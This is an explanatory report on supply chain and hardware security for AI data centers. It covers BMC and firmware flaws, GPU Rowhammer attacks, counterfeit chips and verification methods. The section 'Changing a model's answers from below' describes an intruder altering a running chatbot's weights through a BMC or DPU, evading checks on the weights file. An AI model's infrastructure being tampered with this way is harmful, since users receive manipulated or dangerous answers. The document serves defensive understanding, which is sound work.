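# Supply Chain Verification and Hardening Standards for AI Data Centers

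## What is an AI data center made of, and what does it need protecting from?

An AI data center is a building or campus used mainly to train or run AI models. It holds thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built for the arithmetic AI models need. It also holds the networks and storage that supply them with data, and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Supply chain verification means checking where this equipment came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Hardening means changing equipment, buildings and procedures to make attacks and failures less likely or less damaging.

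The sites are large and few. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Fifteen of the sites are in Texas, including Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Abilene will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost about $32 billion. In April 2026, about 0.6 GW of its planned 1.2 GW was running, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

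AI data centers do not yet have an established security standard (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is the closest thing to a start on one. Public comment closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST's document history shows no version later than the July draft (NIST, 2026). The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling controls, and the supply chain to separate work.

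### One training job, four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones (access, data storage, management and computing), a scheme that NIST had already used for scientific supercomputers. When a company trains a language model, its engineers enter through the access zone, which checks their identity and permissions. A data transfer node in the same zone brings in the training data and sends it to the data storage zone, where cheap bulk storage keeps the raw text, video and documents, and faster disks hold whatever the job will need next. In the management zone, a scheduler decides which machines in the computing zone get the job, and administrators configure the equipment and watch the logs.

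The work happens in the computing zone, where each server carries several accelerators with very fast memory packaged beside the processor. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so the software spreads the job over thousands of chips. These must keep exchanging corrections to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A fast short-range network, such as NVLink, connects the accelerators within a rack, and a second fast internal network, such as InfiniBand, connects the racks. In NVIDIA's newest rack, 72 GPUs behave as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

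Because the job is tightly coupled, one failed server can halt a run of several weeks, and hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The job therefore regularly saves a snapshot of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, to storage so that it can restart from there. Each checkpoint is another copy of the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. When the run ends, the finished weights stay in storage or leave through the access zone. If the site also serves the public, a gateway in the access zone receives users' requests and passes them to servers that run the model.

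Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls it beneath the operating system. Servers, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers all have it, but the engineers who train models seldom see it. It runs with high privileges and survives reinstallation of the operating system, so an attacker who alters it can remain on the device for a long time.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on a server's main board. It lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. They can turn the server on, change how it starts, and install new firmware. BMCs connect to the management zone over a management network, which administrators keep separate from the network that carries the computing work.

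The number of BMCs per rack is growing. The chip maker Aspeed counted 87 in a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 servers, compared with 12 in a rack of the older H100 type (Taipei Times, 2024). Its competitor Nuvoton has since put the figure at 120 per rack (Liu, *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120*). Both companies sell BMC chips, so they have an incentive to advertise the growth. Even so, a buyer who wants to verify one modern rack now has to consider roughly a hundred small computers besides the accelerators.

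### From the power line to the chip

An ordinary company data center draws between 1 and 20 megawatts (MW), according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that AI sites above 100 MW connect directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. Beyond the grid connection, the electrical layout is fairly uniform, and *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes it in a design that favors no manufacturer.

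The line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to roughly 12 to 35 kilovolts for distribution across the campus. Switchgear (heavy switches and breakers) then divides the supply among blocks of the building. At each block, a smaller transformer lowers the voltage again, typically to 480 volts in the United States. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics carry the load from the loss of grid power until the generators start, and a distribution unit sends it to the racks. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps, in which converters in the rack turn the current into direct current, commonly at 48 volts, and converters beside the processor lower the voltage to about one volt.

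When the grid supply fails, the UPS takes over at once. If the failure lasts more than a few seconds, a standby generator starts and an automatic switch connects the block to it.

Challa and colleagues calculate that a site with 500 MW of computing load would have 200 blocks, each with its own transformer and generator, plus 800 UPS modules and 2,400 distribution units. The same site would have four very large transformers at the grid end, one of them a spare. (Engineers call one spare unit N+1 and a complete second set 2N.) A fault near the racks therefore usually disables one block, while a fault near the grid can disable a large share of the campus. The large transformers also take longer to replace. Song and colleagues cite International Energy Agency figures showing that lead times for large transformers and power cables about doubled between 2021 and 2024.

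Newer designs move some of this equipment into the racks. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes battery units in each rack that replace the central UPS and could save about 10 percent of the energy used in power delivery. Someone must then buy, inspect and update batteries in every rack instead of in a few rooms.

Almost all the electricity ends up as heat. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) describes the cooling system the company is now installing. A closed loop carries a mixture of water and glycol at about 45 °C past the chips, and dry coolers then release the heat to the outside air without evaporating water.

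The controllers that run pumps, valves and fans are part of the site's operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power, cooling and door locks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, lists cooling systems and building-management software among the ways a foreign adversary could get in. It gives the example of an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, in which the attackers raised the temperature until the affected stores had to throw out stock. Data center cooling differs from supermarket refrigeration, but it also depends on controllers, and overheated processors have to slow down or stop.

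The last component is the fiber that connects the data center to the outside. It carries users' requests and training data, and increasingly the traffic between sites that train a model together. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft joins several sites with dedicated fiber so that they can work on one model almost in real time. The computing zone's internal network then extends over hundreds of kilometers of unfenced cable, where an attacker can try to intercept the traffic or cut the line.

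### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

People who speak of "securing" such a site may mean any of three things, and measures against one often do nothing about the others.

Thieves may target a data center's model weights or its chips. Weights are files, which a thief could copy from the storage zone, a checkpoint or an accelerator's memory. The copy would usually leave through the access zone and the fiber behind it, but it could also leave on a disk. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* ask operators to track and destroy decommissioned hardware because someone could recover weights from it. Chips are worth stealing for their price and because US export controls keep the most advanced ones from some buyers. They leave by truck, and the weak points are the warehouse, the loading dock and the resale of used equipment. A distillation attack is a kind of theft that needs no break-in and that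 hardware inspection cannot stop. In this attack, a customer sends a model huge numbers of ordinary queries and trains an imitation on the answers.

Sabotage means that the equipment or the model does something other than what its owner believes. It can enter before delivery, through an altered board or firmware image, or later through an update, a maintenance visit, a BMC or poisoned training data. It can also enter through OT, whose firmware comes from vendors that have little to do with computing. Sabotage is hard to detect because equipment can also malfunction without being tampered with. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory tests returns wrong results without any error message. An operator who finds a training run going wrong may have trouble telling whether the cause is sabotage or defective hardware.

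Loss of service has the widest range of causes, and many don't involve an attacker. A failure in the grid supply, transformers, UPS, generators, cooling, scheduler or external fiber can stop work if the failed part has no backup. Attackers can flood the gateway with requests that take a lot of compute. They can also use explosives. WilmerHale cites the drone strikes of March 2026, which hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates.

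The same route of attack can lead to different harms. An intruder who controls a server's BMC may be able to reach the server's data, replace its firmware or turn it off. A list of "critical components" sorted by harm will therefore include some parts, such as the BMC, several times.

### One server, many hands

Many companies contribute to a GB200 server at Abilene, where Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025 (Futuriom, *Crusoe*, 2025). NVIDIA designed the server's accelerators but did not manufacture them. Its *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that produce the silicon wafers. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. The BMC chip is probably from Aspeed, a Taiwanese firm that dominates the market, according to DIGITIMES. The BMC firmware and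 boot firmware may come from another company, such as AMI, which sells both to makers of servers in this family (AMI, 2025). Oracle then buys the server and has it installed in a building built by Crusoe, an AI infrastructure developer.

That makes eight firms before the system is switched on, in three countries if the memory is Korean. The true number is much higher, because this count leaves out circuit boards, cables, power converters and pumps. For the successor system, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA (2026) cites more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. NVIDIA lists its main suppliers for its products as a whole, so tracing a particular server would require the records linked to its serial numbers.

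Knowing where equipment was made is also not enough. WilmerHale advises developers to establish where equipment and its firmware and software are designed, manufactured, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced. A UPS built in Ohio, for example, might get its updates from a server abroad.

Responsibility for the physical site is also divided among several companies. Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the Abilene site. According to press reports quoted by Siegler, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site, while Oracle is leasing it for 15 years, buying the chips and leasing the computing power to OpenAI. Futuriom, however, says that Lancium, an energy infrastructure firm, owns the campus. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, limits Lancium's role to finding the land and providing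 the power infrastructure. These accounts may well be consistent, since land and buildings can have different owners, but a law that put a duty on "the owner" of Abilene would have to specify which owner it meant.

| Party | What it answers for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The circuits, and the firmware it supplies with them | NVIDIA |
| Foundry | Making the silicon to the design | TSMC, Samsung |
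| Server assembler | The finished machine and the parts put into it | Hon Hai, Wistron |
| Equipment vendor | Power and cooling equipment, its controllers and often its servicing | Schneider Electric, Vertiv |
| Building owner | The structure, its plant and the physical perimeter | Crusoe and its partners |
| Cloud operator | Servers, management network, user access | Oracle |
| Model developer | Weights, training code and training data | OpenAI |
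| Tenant | Its own data, accounts and software | OpenAI, as Oracle's customer |
| Utility | Supply up to the connection point | The local grid company |

The boundaries between parties depend on the contracts. Google designs its own accelerators and runs them in its own data centers, so several rows combine into one. At a shared site, the last few parties have reason to distrust each other. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way trust dilemma, in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the building's machines from code that either of them brings in.

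### What a government can ask for

The first possible demand is proof of provenance, the documented history of who designed, made, assembled, shipped and serviced a part. This proof helps mainly against sabotage, though it can also help trace diverted chips. Foundries, assemblers and vendors hold most of the evidence, and many of them are abroad, while a national government can most easily reach the buyer. Even clean records don't show whether someone altered the part after the last signature.

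A government can also require the site to keep running when something fails. Where the equipment was made hardly matters for this requirement, since a generator from a trusted country may still fail to start. The site needs spare capacity and a backup that is independent of the main system. Two UPS units with the same faulty firmware can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. No single party can meet the requirement alone, because the building owner, the cloud operator and the utility each control part of what keeps the site running.

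The remaining demand is to report incidents. A report comes too late for the affected site, but it can warn others that bought the same equipment. However, knowledge of incidents is also scattered among different companies. At a site like Abilene, the building's owner may be the first to notice a cooling fault, while the cloud operator or the model developer may be the first to notice copied weights. All of them may miss a tampered board, in which case a duty to report has no effect until somebody inspects the hardware.

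## What weaknesses have been found in the chips, servers and firmware?

Attackers have used at least one serious flaw in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), and researchers have demonstrated other weaknesses in the laboratory. The most famous allegation, that Chinese spies hid extra chips on server boards, remains unproven. Buyers should distinguish between these cases because they can usually install a fix for a flaw in a genuine product, but would have to find a planted part before they could deal with it.

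### A flaw that attackers have used

AMI, a US company, sells its BMC software, MegaRAC SPx, to many server makers. According to *A Historic First* by the security firm Eclypsium, the firm disclosed in March 2025 that an attacker could bypass the software's login remotely. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-54085 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

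The attacker needs only a connection to the BMC, not a password. At a well-run site, the BMC is on a separate management network that the attacker must get into first. Some owners don't keep it separate, and Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices, shows an example of a MegaRAC login page it found online.

An intruder who gets in has an administrator's powers. According to Eclypsium's disclosure, the intruder could also ruin components on the board or make the server restart endlessly. Eclypsium has also warned that BMC flaws in NVIDIA's DGX servers, which companies buy for AI work, could let an attacker install a lasting backdoor and so control the models and training data on the machine. Eclypsium sells tools that check firmware, so these warnings also promote its products.

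Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on machines from HPE, ASUS and ASRock Rack. The HPE model, the Cray XD670, is an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product. The deadline was binding for federal civilian agencies but not for private data centers.

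Little else is public about the attacks that used this flaw. CISA's alert names no attacker or victim, and SIRP's *CVE-2024-54085 on CISA KEV*, a copy of the catalogue entry, lists use by ransomware gangs as unknown. It is not known whether an AI data center was among the targets.

AMI supplied a fix, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner then had to install that firmware. When CISA issued its alert, more than three months after the disclosure, companies were still struggling with incomplete patches from their vendors, according to Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

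A buyer who splits an order between two brands to spread the risk may therefore get the same BMC software from both. It helps to ask the seller who wrote that software, which version is on the machine, and how quickly the seller passes on fixes. A country-of-origin rule would not have protected a US buyer from this flaw, because the flaw was in an American product.

### Changing a model's answers from below

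On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an intruder with this kind of access could do to a chatbot. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner, and the test ran on an NVIDIA platform. Lyngaas (2026) broke the story for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

The test assumed an attacker who already controlled either the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the research, certain protections also had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory, including the weights of the running model.

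The researchers produced two altered models. One gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. The other advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

A careful operator checks the weights file before loading it, usually by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the developer's original. That check would have passed in this case because the change came afterwards. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the file the operator trusted and the model producing answers.

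Besides the BMC and the DPU, attackers could use the operating system, drivers, firmware or memory controllers to bias a model, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, which describes the host machine as the easiest target. Geller also quotes the example of a small change that could push a coding model toward weaker security checks in the programs it writes, which would matter more to a software company than a wrong forecast.

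NVIDIA accepts the scenario but plays down the danger. Its spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such hypothetical attacks and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium replies that protections work only if the operator configures them properly. CNN asked two outside hardware experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Both companies have a commercial interest in the issue, and NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the same time.

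The two positions are compatible. The demonstration shows what an intruder can achieve after gaining deep access to a badly configured server, but not how often intruders get that far. The AMI flaw shows that attackers do sometimes get control of a BMC. Whether they could then alter a model depends on settings that customers renting computing power cannot see, but those customers can ask the cloud operator whether the memory protections are on and who checks that they stay on.

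### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program activates one row repeatedly in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighboring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it in the memory of a graphics card.

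The researchers targeted NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker is an ordinary customer who shares the GPU with the victim and can run programs on it. The attack works only when the card's error correction, which stores extra check bits and uses them to repair mistakes, is off. The researchers found eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested.

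Flipping one bit was enough to ruin an image-recognition model's accuracy. The figures below are for one of the eight bits and show the share of test pictures that each model labeled correctly. Each figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, which together took about half an hour per model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
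| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test has 1,000 possible labels, so random guessing would score about 0.1 percent. The models had in effect stopped working.

The damage depends on which bit flips. These models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with some bits for the digits and five for the exponent, which sets the scale. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, large enough to overwhelm the effect of the weights around it. The researchers also tried flipping two of the digit bits, which barely changed accuracy.

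Such a collapse is easy to notice, unlike the altered chatbots in the Eclypsium test. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which repaired the single flips but used about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent.

Four further attacks in 2026 had a more ambitious aim, which was to take over the whole computer. The researchers did this by corrupting the tables that tell a GPU which memory belongs to which program. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the bit-flip rates on the A6000 with error correction off. The IOMMU, mentioned in the table, is a hardware unit that limits which parts of a computer's main memory a device can reach.

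| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined model accuracy, error correction off |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Took over the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Took over the computer, error correction on |

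The jump in the last row matters because error correction on these cards can repair only one wrong bit in every 16 bytes of data. It can detect two, but three may go undetected or cause it to change a correct bit. When a gigabyte has 16 flips, two almost never land in the same 16 bytes, but when it has 100,000, some do. Across four models of workstation GPU, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips in the sections they tested.

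On an A6000 with error correction on, the double flips caused a crash about once an hour. The researchers estimate that a cloud machine under constant attack would lose about 5.5 hours of service a day. They also gained full control of the host computer. With the IOMMU off, a double flip was enough, because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects the error. With the IOMMU on, they needed one of the rare flips that error correction missed altogether. Finding usable bits took about four days, and the takeover took under two minutes.

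NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, and the researchers planned to release their code on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, told its members that NVIDIA still advises owners to turn on error correction but no longer considers it sufficient. NVIDIA also recommends enabling the IOMMU, watching for unusual memory errors, and reviewing who shares a GPU with whom. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, which lies in the memory chips.

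For the largest AI sites, the direct threat looks smaller than these results suggest. A site that trains only one company's models doesn't run outsiders' code on its GPUs. The largest sites' accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither Toronto paper reported any bit flips on the HBM cards it tested. The HBM result is only mildly reassuring, because newer GPUs have error correction inside the HBM chip, which can hide single flips from a tester. The A6000 with error correction on also appeared immune until someone hammered it harder. The exposed buyers are those who rent a share of a workstation card, and they can ask for a card of their own or for one of NVIDIA's modes that keep customers' memory apart.

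As a side effect, GPUThor can cause so many uncorrectable errors that the GPU marks itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An operator who saw the flag would probably return the card to the manufacturer without suspecting sabotage.

### Supermicro's firmware checks

A BMC should accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describe how this check failed repeatedly on boards from Supermicro, a US server maker. Ivanov works for Binarly, another company that sells firmware analysis.

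The design was flawed because the BMC used a list inside each firmware file to determine which parts of that file needed a valid signature, and an attacker could change the list. Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and both problems were disclosed that September. Binarly also bypassed the next fixes. More fixes came out in January 2026, and Ivanov judges that they have solved the problem.

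To use these flaws, an attacker needs high privileges on the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the altered file. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the attacker then gets complete control of the BMC and a way into the server's operating system. The implant survives a restart, and on one of the boards it worked even when Supermicro's root-of-trust feature, a hardware protection meant to guarantee genuine firmware, was switched on.

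The severity scores are moderate because of the privileges an attacker needs. Binarly rates one of the September flaws at 7.2 out of 10, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 6.6 for the same flaw and 6.4 for the other. CISA rates the technical impact as "total" and records no exploitation, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and GCVE (2025).

A moderate severity score can be misleading about supply chain risk because it is based on the assumption that high privileges are hard to get. A reseller, repair technician or previous renter may have legitimately had those privileges before the server reached its present owner. For them, the signature check was the main obstacle to leaving malicious firmware on the machine.

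Supermicro has kept the same signing keys since the last fix, although Ivanov found that other checks now block a return to the old, vulnerable versions. On one of the two boards, the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an intruder who already controls that system might bypass them. Ivanov tested ordinary server boards, so a buyer of Supermicro's GPU servers would have to ask whether they contain the same code. Customers who rent machines or buy them used have more reason to reinstall the BMC firmware from a trusted copy, preferably by a method that doesn't rely on the BMC itself.

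### The spy chips that nobody has produced

All the cases so far concern mistakes in genuine products. In October 2018, however, the Bloomberg Businessweek cover story *The Big Hack* alleged that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories in China to add a chip about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards. The chip could supposedly tamper with the server through its BMC. According to the story, almost 30 companies had received such boards, and Apple and Amazon had found them in 2015. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources from government and the companies.

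Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards, including some of the type in the article, and reported in December 2018 that they had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further accounts from former officials in February 2021, but it has never produced a board for outsiders to examine.

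The attack is physically possible. In 2019 a security researcher, Monta Elkins, hid a small chip in a Cisco firewall using tools that cost about $200. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden also describe US National Security Agency employees intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing implants and sending it on. That account supports the general idea behind Bloomberg's story, but it involves a different country and a different point in the supply chain, and it doesn't show that the Supermicro boards carried extra hardware.

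A single board with an unexplained chip would have settled the matter, and with thousands of suspect servers, at least one such board should have been found. If the story was true, several large companies and two governments misled the public, and nobody kept a sample. The story's central claim seems more likely to be wrong, although some sources may have described a real investigation, or a firmware problem that was exaggerated as it was retold.

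It is harder to establish whether anyone has since found an implant in an AI data center, because an owner can keep such a discovery secret. The companies with most to gain from a confirmed case cite other evidence. Eclypsium tells prospective customers that AI equipment arrives "in some cases" with tampered or counterfeit components, but names no part or site. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) bases the argument for closer auditing of chips on GPU memory attacks, firmware bypasses and counterfeits. Reports of unexplained communication parts in power inverters have also caused alarm, but they concern electrical equipment and leave the purpose of the parts in doubt.

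### Counterfeit and relabeled accelerators

Chip fraud is much better documented than espionage through chips. Osborne says counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. In the consumer market, repair shops have opened cards sold as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and found older chips with false markings. The fraudster only has to be one of the resellers, and the buyer gets a slower card with no warranty.

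Smugglers have put false labels on genuine chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that sent NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs toward China in breach of export controls. Workers in US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones naming a company that apparently did not exist. The scheme did not require altering the chips, but it matters to buyers on the secondary market because labels and shipping documents evidently prove very little about what is in the box.

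A fake accelerator would be hard to pass off at a large site, because the operator measures each machine's speed before use and an older chip would fail at once. Cheaper equipment gets less attention. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment from China, some of which reached hospitals, schools and the US military. The devices were mostly older models with altered software and added parts to get past Cisco's checks. The motive was money, but those customers had installed modified network hardware without knowing it. Buying from authorized sellers reduces the risk, and so does checking a signed proof of identity from the chip, though that method has weaknesses against attackers with physical access.

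### Why flaws turn up and implants don't

Almost all the publicly known weaknesses are flaws in genuine products. The main ones, in AMI's login, NVIDIA's workstation GPUs and Supermicro's signature check, were all in products sold by US companies. A buyer who wants protection against what attackers and researchers have done should therefore start with prompt firmware updates, a closed management network and the right memory settings. Rules that exclude foreign suppliers address a different danger, for which there is far less public evidence.

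Part of this imbalance exists because flaws in firmware and chip designs are easier to find than planted chips. A researcher can download Supermicro's firmware from its website or rent an A6000 by the hour, and a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them. A planted chip may exist on only a handful of boards in one customer's building. To find it, someone has to open those servers and compare them with a known good design, and a modern rack holds around a hundred BMCs alone. Few owners have a reason to try, and those who find something may prefer not to disclose it or may be asked not to by a government.

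The lack of public cases is only weak evidence against implants, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that only 5 percent of the owners with an implant ever examine the right board, that half of those examinations find it, and that half of the owners who find one disclose it publicly. The chance that any one implant becomes public is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 percent. If ten of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks each had an implant, there would still be an 88 percent chance that none would become public. This calculation does not give any reason to believe that implants are present.

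A better argument that implants are rare is that they are expensive, require help inside a factory or shipping company, and leave physical evidence. Attackers have cheaper ways to get the same control as long as a BMC can have a login that anyone on the network can bypass, or keep accepting altered firmware through three rounds of fixes. This argument weakens as owners fix these software flaws, and it applies least to the best-defended sites, where a foreign intelligence service might find that hardware is the only way in.

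## How can a buyer or inspector check where hardware came from and whether it was altered?

A buyer can read the supplier's documents, compare the delivered parts with a signed list from the factory, obtain proof from each chip of which firmware it started, or open the equipment and inspect it. The later checks depend less on the supplier's word but generally take more work per machine. All four compare the hardware with a record or design that someone else supplied, so none can show that the design was trustworthy.

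| Check | What a pass shows | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The supplier has named its sources and follows set procedures | A false or outdated entry, or tampering after the last signature |
| Signed parts list | The parts that identify themselves are the ones the factory installed | A part that stays silent or reports a copied serial number |
| Attestation | A chip with a key from its maker started known firmware | A stolen key, a flaw in approved firmware, a change after startup |
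| Opening and imaging | The examined unit matches its design | An alteration too small to see, or in a unit nobody examined |

### Parts lists and supplier certificates

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the components of a machine. For a server, it would give the maker and part number of each component, including the main board, the BMC chip, the memory modules and the power converters. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) gives suppliers consistent names for component attributes, a format for the list, and advice on which details to include for which purpose. For example, a buyer who must comply with a ban needs the makers' names and countries, and one worried about shortages needs to know which parts have a single source.

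A component list is most useful when someone discloses a flaw. After AMI disclosed a flaw in its BMC software, an owner with complete records could have searched them for every affected server. A hardware list alone would have shown, say, a BMC chip from Aspeed, but not that the chip ran AMI's software. The buyer therefore also needs a software bill of materials that covers firmware down to the version number.

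The supplier writes the parts list, which often describes a model rather than an individual machine. Manufacturers substitute parts when one runs short during production, so two servers with the same model number can differ. A buyer can ask for a list tied to the serial number, which costs the supplier more to keep.

Several standards are meant to make suppliers' records more reliable. NIST's SP 800-161, last updated in 2024, is written mostly for buyers. It covers how to rank suppliers by risk, what to write into contracts, and how to pass the same demands down to the suppliers' own suppliers. ISO/IEC 20243, which began at The Open Group, an industry consortium, is written for makers and sets out practices against counterfeit and maliciously altered products. A maker can assess itself against the standard or hire an outside assessor, and a buyer should ask which it did.

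The third standard is SCS 9001, from the US trade association TIA. TIA's *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust* describes a Paraguayan tender for modular data centers that requires suppliers of critical components to register under SCS 9001. The standard covers a product's life from design to disposal, including how the supplier traces components and handles updates. TIA says it sets requirements for a supplier's processes and does not certify products.

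All the standards in this family share that limit. An auditor who visits a factory learns how it normally works, which is useful because buyers could not visit the hundreds of factories behind a single system themselves. But no audit of a supplier can rule out tampering after the server leaves the factory.

### Matching the delivered server to the factory's list

To check that a server is the one that left the factory, a buyer needs a record of that machine that nobody could have rewritten in transit. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this with commercial and open-source tools. The method relies on a platform certificate, a digitally signed list of one machine's parts.

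At the end of assembly, the maker records each component's manufacturer, model and serial number in a signed file called a certificate. The certificate also refers to a key inside the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. This stops a fraudster from copying a good server's certificate and sending it with a different server.

When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks the maker's signature and has the TPM prove that it holds the right key. The software then inventories the parts again and compares them with the list. If someone has swapped a memory module or a network card, the serial number will differ. The buyer can repeat the comparison throughout the machine's life, and a technician who replaces a failed part can add a signed record of the change.

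Because of those later changes, a mismatch does not prove tampering. Under the guide's definition, a device has integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was "authorized and expected". Eclypsium, which quotes this definition, was an industry collaborator on the project. The buyer needs someone who can phone the supplier and find out whether the device was repaired before delivery. If nobody follows up on mismatches, staff will learn to ignore them.

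The comparison covers only what software can read. A power converter or a connector usually has no electronic serial number. An attacker who added a hidden chip of the kind Bloomberg described would have no reason to make it readable by software, so the list would still match. Firmware that an attacker controls could also report the expected serial numbers for parts that are no longer there. And if the maker, or someone bribed at its factory, put a bad part on the board before the certificate was signed, the certificate would list that part as an expected component.

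Some suppliers also lock the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes systems that will not start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. The lock makes it harder for someone in a warehouse to run the server and change its firmware, though it doesn't stop them from opening the case.

Platform certificates work best against theft and substitution. Once the maker supports them, they are cheap to use because software does the comparison and can do it for every server. But NIST (2022) designed the guide for laptops and servers, and the pumps, UPS units and switchgear in an AI data center seldom come with anything similar.

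### How a chip proves which firmware it started

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it is running, which another computer can check. It is easily confused with secure boot, in which a device will not start firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Secure boot requires the device to hold only the maker's public key, which is not secret. Ruiloba Portilla explains that attestation requires the chip to keep its own private key, and that anyone who extracts this key can forge the chip's statements.

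Both techniques depend on hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file of any length. Changing one byte of the file produces a very different hash, as two five-letter inputs to the common SHA-256 method show.

| Input | First 16 digits of its hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given firmware file, even one of many megabytes.

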